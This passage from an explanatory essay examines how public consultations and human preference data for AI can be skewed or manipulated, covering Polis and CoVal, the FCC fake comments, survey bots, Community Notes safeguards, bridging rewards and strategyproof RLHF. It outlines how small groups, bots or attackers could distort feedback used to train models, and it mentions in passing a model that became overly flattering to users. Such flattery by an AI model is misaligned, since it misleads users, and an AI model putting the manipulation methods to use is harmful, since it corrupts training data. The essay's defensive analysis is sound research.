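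That argument is incomplete because seeds can influence what people write. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. The first participants therefore had to vote on all 21 seeds, and later participants read what the first ones had written. A seed about free speech could prompt several more statements about free speech even if the seed itself didn't attract unusual support.

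In pilot tests without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed rules outside the scope of the project. Seeds apparently help people understand the task, but their effect on the content is untested. The organisers could test it by running separate consultations with different seeds, much as the music experiment used eight separate charts of the same songs.

Unlike a count of flags, Polis's ranking uses the share of voters who agree, so a statement can't rank higher just because more people saw it.

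In the CoVal study, participants couldn't see the criteria that others had written. This rules out herding, but it also means that nobody else could mark down an eccentric suggestion. One of the study's two scoring methods multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it:

contribution = average rating × n^(1/4)

If one person writes a criterion and rates it +10, it contributes 10 points to an answer that meets it. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rate at +5 on average also contributes 10, because its average is multiplied by 2, the fourth root of 16. One enthusiast can thus influence the score as much as 16 people with a moderate preference. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that the ready-made criteria may have anchored participants' own ideas.

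### What organisers cut and combine

Examples published by the organisers show that editing has an effect. Huang and colleagues dropped a proposal that an AI should report illegal activity, reasoning that a change to its constitution wouldn't enable it to do so. This was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but would be harder to defend for a current AI agent that can send emails. The proposal was also a real preference about how AI should behave, whether or not it was wise.

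The researchers also decided how much weight each idea would get. Anthropic's constitution uses the word "harmless" six times, but the researchers merged repeated ideas in the public one so that an idea wouldn't count more just because several people had submitted it without seeing each other's versions. But independent repetition can be a sign that people care about something. The final public constitution doesn't distinguish between principles that people merely accept and those they consider essential.

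CoVal includes both an unedited list of criteria and a short one, so readers can see the effect of editing. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list contains a criterion to stick to those advantages and avoid moral commentary, and another to assess the effects on gender equality. Both had positive average ratings. Language models and human reviewers produced the short list, which keeps the criterion on gender equality and drops the one against moral commentary. The choice may reflect which criterion had the higher rating, but someone who saw only the short list wouldn't know that participants wanted incompatible things. Hitzig and colleagues say the short lists often reflect the dominant views in the group.

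### What is in the news that week

Many of OpenAI's grant teams found that public opinion on AI changed frequently, "even day-to-day". News is one possible cause. If a company had held a consultation the week GPT-4o became overly flattering, participants would probably have proposed more rules about flattery than a month earlier.

OpenAI doesn't link the changes to particular events, though, and some of them may be noise. If 100 people answer a yes-or-no question on Monday and another 100 on Tuesday, chance alone can easily make the results differ by 14 percentage points. To detect an effect of news, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions before and after an event. Repeating a consultation at different times would at least show which rules people consistently support.

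### Twenty-two million comments

The clearest example of a manipulated consultation comes from outside AI. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

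Fake comments came from both sides. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. Its contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters, but most of them used people's names and addresses without consent. Another 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality. One 19-year-old college student submitted 7.7 million of those with automated software, which was about a third of all comments in the record.

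The attorney general's findings prove large-scale fraud, but they don't prove that the fraud changed the decision. The commission, which voted for repeal in December 2017, wasn't bound by the number of comments.

Even without the fakes, the comments wouldn't have been representative. Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, examined about 800,000 comments that weren't copies of a standard text and found that 99.7% opposed repeal. In a University of Maryland survey that presented arguments from both sides to an invited sample, 83% opposed it. The open call correctly showed that most people opposed repeal, but it barely represented the substantial minority who didn't.

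### Could a few people sway a Polis vote?

A few people could manipulate a consultation on AI rules even when the crowd is large. If all the votes in Huang and colleagues' process were on the 275 statements that survived moderation, those statements averaged about 139 votes each. Suppose a statement with 139 votes had the agreement of 81 of the 90 voters in group A and 41 of the 49 in group B. It would score 0.75 and be included. If three more people from group B voted against it, its score would fall to 0.71 and it would be excluded.

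Participants see only some of the statements, which makes it harder to target a particular one. But Huang and colleagues describe a minimum number of votes and no maximum, so a participant could presumably keep voting until the statement they wanted appeared. An anonymous open consultation would have little protection against three people doing this, or one person with three accounts.

Limiting a consultation to invited people is a strong defence against organised campaigns. A campaign with 10,000 members would have about a 4% chance of getting at least one member into a random sample of 1,002 American adults. Real survey panels aren't random samples, and a campaign could tell its members to join one, but those members would still have to wait to be invited to the right survey. There is no evidence that anyone has tried this in a consultation about AI.

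### Can an invited participant be a bot?

AI may weaken that defence. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that used a language model to answer online surveys in the character of a particular person. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks, which are trick questions meant to catch careless people and bots. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers, at about five cents each, would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

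Westwood's tests show what such a program can do, but not how many are already answering surveys. A program that passes attention checks may still be kept off a panel, since a company can verify people's identities and look for several accounts on one device. Most people who run survey bots presumably want the payment and don't care about the result. Their bots' answers would add noise to a consultation but wouldn't all support the same rule.

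Real participants also use AI, and this is better documented. In a 2025 study by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, 34% of people on a research platform said they had used a language model to answer open-ended survey questions. OpenAI's survey relied on written explanations, and Polis relies on written statements. If many participants ask a chatbot what rules AI should follow, a company could mistake its own model's values for the public's.

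### Is an invited panel worth the cost?

Invited samples are much smaller than open calls, but a larger sample reduces only random error. With 1,000 randomly chosen people, a result is usually within about 3 percentage points of the truth. With 80,508, it would be within about 0.35 points if they were chosen at random, but making an open call larger wouldn't shrink the 10-point gap between daily AI users and the general public. A panel of 1,000 is therefore the better guide to what the public thinks. Open calls are still useful for discovering concerns the organisers hadn't thought of, because it matters less how many people share them.

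Invited samples are also becoming more common in preference data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Meta dataset with 15,000 participants from YouGov panels in five countries.

A panel can also give people time to hear arguments and change their minds. Huang and colleagues' participants only voted and wrote statements, and the researchers suggest that discussion could have produced more considered views. The Collective Dialogues team's results are encouraging, since its guidelines won support from all parties even on vaccines. But each session outvoted a small group who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions. Deliberation doesn't remove that kind of disagreement, and it gives organisers more influence because they choose the background material and often the moderators.

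The bigger drawback of an invited process is that the organisers control it. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises projects of this kind because people provide input but have no power over the final model. This is true of the processes run by Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback as one source of changes to the rules, but OpenAI's own staff approve the final text.

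OpenAI has a fair reason for keeping the final decision. People who rank individual answers may approve of a well-written political message without considering what could happen if somebody generated a million of them, each aimed at a different voter. Still, a company that can reject any result will find it hard to persuade people that the public decided. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts.

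## Which safeguards carry over to preference data and public input?

Platforms and researchers have found many ways to make crowd judgements harder to distort. AI developers could use most of them for preference data and public consultations, but have tested only a few. Each method also has a drawback, usually fewer ratings or more expensive ones.

### Hiding votes and names

Hiding earlier votes prevents herding, because raters can't follow a score they can't see. The experiments with fake upvotes and download counts suggest that this would help on platforms, though readers also use scores to find posts worth reading. A site could reveal the score once a visitor has voted. Companies that pay for comparisons lose almost nothing by hiding other people's choices. Organisers of a consultation can hide vote totals too, but participants still have to read one another's statements to vote on them.

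Hiding authors' names stops people from voting based on reputation or to return a favour. Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Identity effects in social media* by randomly hiding commenters' usernames from some viewers of a social news site. The experiment ran for 89 weeks and covered more than 6,400 viewers and nearly 350,000 comments, according to MIT Sloan (2022). When names were visible, people voted faster and favoured commenters who had good reputations or had previously upvoted them.

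Visible names accounted for 28–61% of the variation in voting associated with a commenter's output, reputation and past votes for the viewer. MIT Sloan's press release describes this as over half of the variation in all voting decisions, which is a much bigger claim. *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media* (Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit, 2024) reports a reanalysis that generally found stronger statistical evidence for the original claims. Taylor and colleagues also found in simulations that a site could improve the quality of what it shows by using votes on anonymised comments in its ranking.

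Chatbot leaderboards already hide the models' names, but people who recognise a model's style can still identify it. Hiding party labels has a similar weakness. Pairs in the experiment by Juncosa and colleagues wrote better notes when they didn't know each other's party, but readers of a real note can often guess its author's politics from its argument. Hiding names also removes useful information, since raters might reasonably give more weight to a pharmacist's correction about a drug dose.

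### Taking away the choice of what to rate

Volunteers who choose what to rate can concentrate on their opponents or on a target their group has picked. Nudo and colleagues found that volunteers on Community Notes keep returning to posts by the same authors.

Assigning notes to raters at random would make brigading much harder. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 raters belong to a brigade. If they can choose what to rate, all 100 can vote on the same note. If the platform instead gives each note to 15 randomly chosen raters, the chance that three or more of them belong to the brigade is about one in 2,400.

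Indirect evidence suggests that assigning people what to rate also improves accuracy. Small, politically balanced groups matched professional fact-checkers when researchers chose the articles. X only encourages people to rate particular notes. A 2024 copy of Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking* describes an optional tab with 10 posts whose notes need ratings, meant to bring people with different perspectives to each note.

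Random assignment is easy when a company pays its raters, but it may send a medical question to someone who can't judge the answer. The company can reduce this problem by choosing at random among qualified people. In a public consultation, organisers could randomly choose which statements each participant sees and limit how many votes each can cast, so that no one can keep voting until a particular statement appears.

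### Checking volunteers against a sample

X also uses invited raters to check its volunteers. It asks a population sample to rate notes and calculates a separate score from their ratings. A note that would otherwise qualify stays hidden if its score from this sample is clearly lower.

The rule can block a weak note that a coordinated group has promoted, but it can't restore a good note that a group has voted down, such as the correction about Jacqueline Kennedy that disappeared after a Telegram channel asked its subscribers to reject it.

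The gap has to be clear because small samples are noisy. If 80% of potential raters would approve a note, approval among 20 sampled raters could easily fall anywhere from 60% to 95%. A rule that reacted to small gaps would often hide good notes by chance.

A chatbot company could run the same check on thumbs clicks by asking randomly selected users to rate an answer and comparing their ratings with unprompted clicks. If enough of the invited users respond, this would show whether the people who click are unusual. It might not have caught GPT-4o's flattery, though, because a representative sample of users can enjoy flattery too.

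### Limiting the busiest raters

Activity caps limit the influence of a few very active people. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that the most active 1% of Community Notes raters give 23.1% of the ratings and the most active 10% give 61.5%.

Suppose, for simplicity, that people in the top 1% are all equally active, and that the same is true within the next 9% and within the remaining 90%. People in the top 1% then rate about 23 times as often as the average person. If X capped the ratings it counted from each person at five times the average, the top group's share would fall to about 6%, but X would discard 18% of all ratings.

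A gentler rule would let a person's influence grow with the square root of the number of ratings they give, so someone who gives 100 times as many ratings as another person would have 10 times the influence. This would also cut the top 1%'s share to about 6%, but each extra rating would still add to a person's influence.

Nudo and colleagues suggested such limits but didn't test whether they would improve the published notes. The limits could mean losing good notes that only very active people bother to rate. The algorithm can also estimate busy raters' viewpoints more reliably than those of occasional raters. According to *Two Fault Lines*, notes rated mainly by occasional contributors are more exposed to random error. X could use all of a busy person's ratings to estimate their viewpoint, but limit how much those ratings affect each note's score.

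A developer can apply the same limits to preference data if it records who made each comparison. If it employs only 40 contractors, giving them equal workloads from the start is cheaper than discarding work it has paid for. Limits on volunteers are weaker because one person may have several accounts.

### Past accuracy and known answers

Giving more weight to accurate raters should reduce the damage from careless ones. A 2024 copy of Community Notes' *Contributor scores* describes scores that give more influence to people with good records. X requires 10 ratings before a new rater's judgements can count. A writer's score is the share of their notes rated helpful minus five times the share rated not helpful, so someone with five helpful notes and one unhelpful one scores zero. This discourages careless writing but may also discourage people from writing about divisive subjects.

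It is hard to decide which raters were accurate. *Community Notes by X* explains that Community Notes judges raters by how well they predict the group's verdict. If a developer judged raters the same way with ordinary preference data, it could entrench the majority's preferences.

Suppose 60 raters share one set of tastes and 40 share another, and the two groups agree on five out of ten comparisons. If majority vote decides the correct answers, the larger group matches all ten and the smaller group matches only five. A filter that requires two-thirds accuracy would then remove all 40 people in the smaller group, and the remaining data would look unanimous. Bridging gives Community Notes some protection against this, because notes that divide the two sides usually remain undecided. But simulations by Truong and colleagues showed that a coordinated group can still corrupt the standard used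 to judge raters.

Known-answer checks avoid this circularity. The organiser mixes in items whose answers it has established independently, then compares raters' answers with them. Suppose a rater must get at least eight out of ten two-way comparisons right to pass. Someone clicking at random has about a 5% chance of passing, while someone who gets 95% of comparisons right has a 99% chance.

Checks on AI feedback should include fluent answers with factual errors, because crowdworkers tended to miss such errors in Wu and Aji's experiment. But a dishonest rater, or a survey bot like Westwood's, can answer the checks correctly and lie about everything else. Checks also don't work for questions such as which of two poems is better, or which rule a chatbot should follow.

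Li and colleagues suggest helping raters instead of excluding them. One AI would look for flaws in a note's sources and reasoning while another defended the note, and the rater would decide between them. They haven't tested this, and both AIs could overlook the same mistake.

### Correcting for exposure and style

An item that few people see gets few ratings, which can hide both its strengths and its faults. The late-arriving AI notes that Li and Bakker submitted reached helpful status less often than human notes, but raters also rejected them less often (1.1%, compared with 4.1%). Using ratings only from people who had rated every note on a post removed the disadvantage of arriving late, but it also left out everyone else's judgement.

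For chatbots, Wang and colleagues have tested their correction for missing reactions only on simulated feedback. A company could avoid much of the problem by asking for feedback on randomly chosen answers.

Researchers have tested style corrections on real human feedback for AI. Chatbot Arena's correction changed many models' ranks. To correct for style within the reward model itself, Bharadwaj and colleagues gave it extra training on pairs of answers that differed in features such as length and vagueness. Its choices then differed from the human majority's on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%, so most of the disagreement remained. Style corrections can also penalise an answer that is long because it explains more.

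### Letting outsiders check

Publishing the data lets outsiders look for problems that the organisers missed or would prefer not to discuss. X makes the Community Notes algorithm and its data public so that anyone can audit them. This allowed Nudo and colleagues to remove the busiest raters from the data and recalculate the results, and Chuai and colleagues to rerun the algorithm without ratings from a note's opponents.

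The published data don't show who wrote the post that a note is about, so Nudo and colleagues could study political leanings only in a subset for which earlier researchers had identified the authors.

Publishing data can also help attackers. In the simulations by Min and colleagues, attackers on Chatbot Arena gained more when they could see the full voting history. Delaying publication would reduce this advantage. X waits 48 hours before releasing data on the status of notes, according to Miller and colleagues.

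Chatbot conversations are also more private than notes on public posts. A developer could withhold the text and publish an anonymous ID for each rater, their choices and basic measurements of the answers, or let approved auditors see the rest. For public consultations, organisers can publish every statement they removed or merged, and why. OpenAI's CoVal dataset partly does this by including both full and shortened lists.

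### Replacing the average with a bridging score

Better data don't settle how to combine the ratings of people who want different things. Instead of putting everybody on one scale, a bridging reward would separate the appeal that an answer has for everyone from the appeal that depends on the rater:

r_u(A) = c(A) + w_u × v(A)

Here r_u(A) is the reward that rater u gives answer A, c(A) is the part of that reward that all raters share, w_u is the rater's position on the main divide, and v(A) is how strongly the answer appeals to one side. The developer would fit these numbers to the preference data and then train the language model on c alone.

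This can reverse the result. In the earlier example of a 70% majority that usually preferred A and a 30% minority that strongly preferred B, the reward gap was 1.39 for the majority, −2.20 for the minority and 0.36 for everyone pooled. If the two groups have positions of +1 and −1, the shared gap is the midpoint:

(1.39 − 2.20) / 2 = −0.41

The bridging reward favours B because the minority feels more strongly. But only 41% of people would get the answer they prefer if everyone got B, compared with 59% if everyone got A. This simple version also counts the two groups equally whatever their size, which gives people a reason to create what looks like a separate group. Bridging is more useful when both groups like a third answer almost as much as their favourite.

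*LoRe* (2025) describes a reward model with a similar structure. It learns a small set of basic reward functions and treats each person's taste as a mixture of them. It can estimate a new user's mixture from a handful of comparisons, which is useful because a chatbot user may supply very few, whereas Community Notes can learn a rater's viewpoint from many ratings. However, *LoRe* uses the method to personalise answers and doesn't look for answers that opposed groups both accept.

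Other projects have tried to reward agreement. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), participants wrote opinions on political and moral questions. A reward model predicted how each participant would rate a draft statement, and the system picked the draft expected to appeal most to the group. Participants preferred the best model's statements to the best human-written opinion more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left out some participants' opinions, those participants were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement.

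Miller and colleagues cite a later system that combines existing Community Notes into new drafts. It predicts how a varied group of raters would judge each one and uses the Community Notes algorithm to choose among the drafts. Recruited participants preferred its notes to the best existing ones about three quarters of the time.

X's Community Writer has been tried on a much larger scale. Of the ratings given to its notes, 29% went to notes that reached helpful status, compared with 17% for notes by top human writers. These figures reflect the entire system, including the models that choose posts and delete failing notes. None of these projects trained two otherwise identical models, one on a pooled reward and one on a bridging reward, so they don't show how much the bridging reward would help.

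### Can a rule make honesty the best policy?

Raters who know how a company combines their preferences may exaggerate to get the result they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, here called Ann and Ben. Ann cares only about detail, and Ben cares only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 for both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth. If both raters are honest, their combined satisfaction is 1 with A and 0.75 with B, so A wins.

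Suppose Ann pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail. She now appears to get nothing from A, so A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins with 0.75. Ann's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0. She can do this without fake accounts or unusual access.

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of raters. With 40 raters, that is 2.5%, and collecting more comparisons doesn't raise that limit.

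The theorem assumes that a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features of the answers, that raters' tastes can differ in any way, and that raters care only about how the final model behaves. It also assumes that the company can't pay raters to be honest.

The proof uses a classic result about voting, that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between the same two options every time. Suppose it always follows Ann, one of 40 raters. Everybody loves one answer, but Ann slightly prefers another that the other 39 consider worthless. Choosing Ann's favorite reduces average satisfaction to about one fortieth of what it could have been. Real disagreements are rarely this extreme, so the theorem doesn't mean a strategyproof method would usually do so badly.

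A further assumption makes a better compromise possible. The researchers' method estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median weight for each feature, while allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose five raters give warmth weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The average is 0.38 and the median is 0.3. If the last rater claims a weight of 5 instead, the average rises to 1.2, but the median stays at 0.3.

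Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a rater gains less and less from lying under this method as each rater supplies more comparisons, provided the comparisons cover the relevant kinds of answer. The result also approaches the best possible average as the numbers of raters and comparisons increase. But this also assumes that a model can adjust the average level of each feature independently, which is doubtful for language models because a more detailed answer is usually longer.

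The method also needs a lot of data. If the number of raters doubles, each rater has to make about four times as many comparisons to keep one part of the paper's error bound constant. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the method on a language model.

Another approach limits the damage from false feedback without trying to make people honest. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate the most harm an attacker can do while watching a model learn and adjusting the false data in response. A developer can reduce that harm by adding noise or penalising large changes, but this can also make the model less accurate when everyone is honest. So far, the researchers have calculated the maximum harm only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, which are far simpler than the reward models used for chatbots.

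### When a few raters notice a real harm

The main objection to these aggregation rules is that they can discount people who are right. Suppose 100 people rate an answer about a painkiller, and only three notice that it leaves out a dangerous drug interaction. An average would barely change, and a median wouldn't change at all. A bridging score would also treat the answer as widely accepted if those three people had little else in common. A filter based on agreement might even discard their future ratings.

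The people who notice a harm may also belong to a group that existing systems serve badly. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examines reward models' biases against African American Language. If only a few raters speak a dialect, a rule that discards unusual preferences could remove the evidence that the model treats those speakers unfairly. The Community Notes simulations by Truong and colleagues showed that a strict agreement rule can hide a lot even when every rater is honest.

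A developer can avoid part of this problem by investigating after a single report of harm, as YouTube does under its policy on flags, rather than counting reports as votes. In a vote, three people reporting harm would lose to 97 on the other side.

Suppose five people read each of 100,000 answers, 50 of which contain a hidden danger. Each reader has a 20% chance of noticing a danger and a 0.5% chance of raising a false alarm about a harmless answer. If an answer counts as dangerous only when at least three readers report it, the developer will find about three of the 50. If a single report triggers a review, reviewers will see about 34 of the 50, but they will have to check about 2,500 answers, which will take roughly 210 hours at five minutes each.

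This is feasible for a training dataset but much harder for a chatbot that gives a billion answers a day. If users reported only 0.1% of them, the company would have a million reports to check each day. Organised groups could also hide real reports among false ones. The company could give priority to people whose earlier reports were correct, but it would still have to decide which reports those were. AI reviewers could handle more reports, though they may miss the same harms as the chatbot if developers trained them on similar preferences.

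Reviewers also need a standard that doesn't depend on the crowd. They can look up a drug interaction, but they may be no better than the original raters at recognising an insult to a group they don't belong to. When Facebook users reported the kiss in *EastEnders*, the company initially made the wrong decision.

In a public consultation, a warning from one participant could likewise prompt organisers to investigate a possible harm, even if it got few votes. But an investigation can't settle a disagreement about values. If a minority thinks a chatbot should never help someone end a pregnancy and the majority disagrees, there is no missing fact for a reviewer to find. The developer has to choose one rule for everyone or let the model answer people differently, and someone still has to decide how much the answers may differ.
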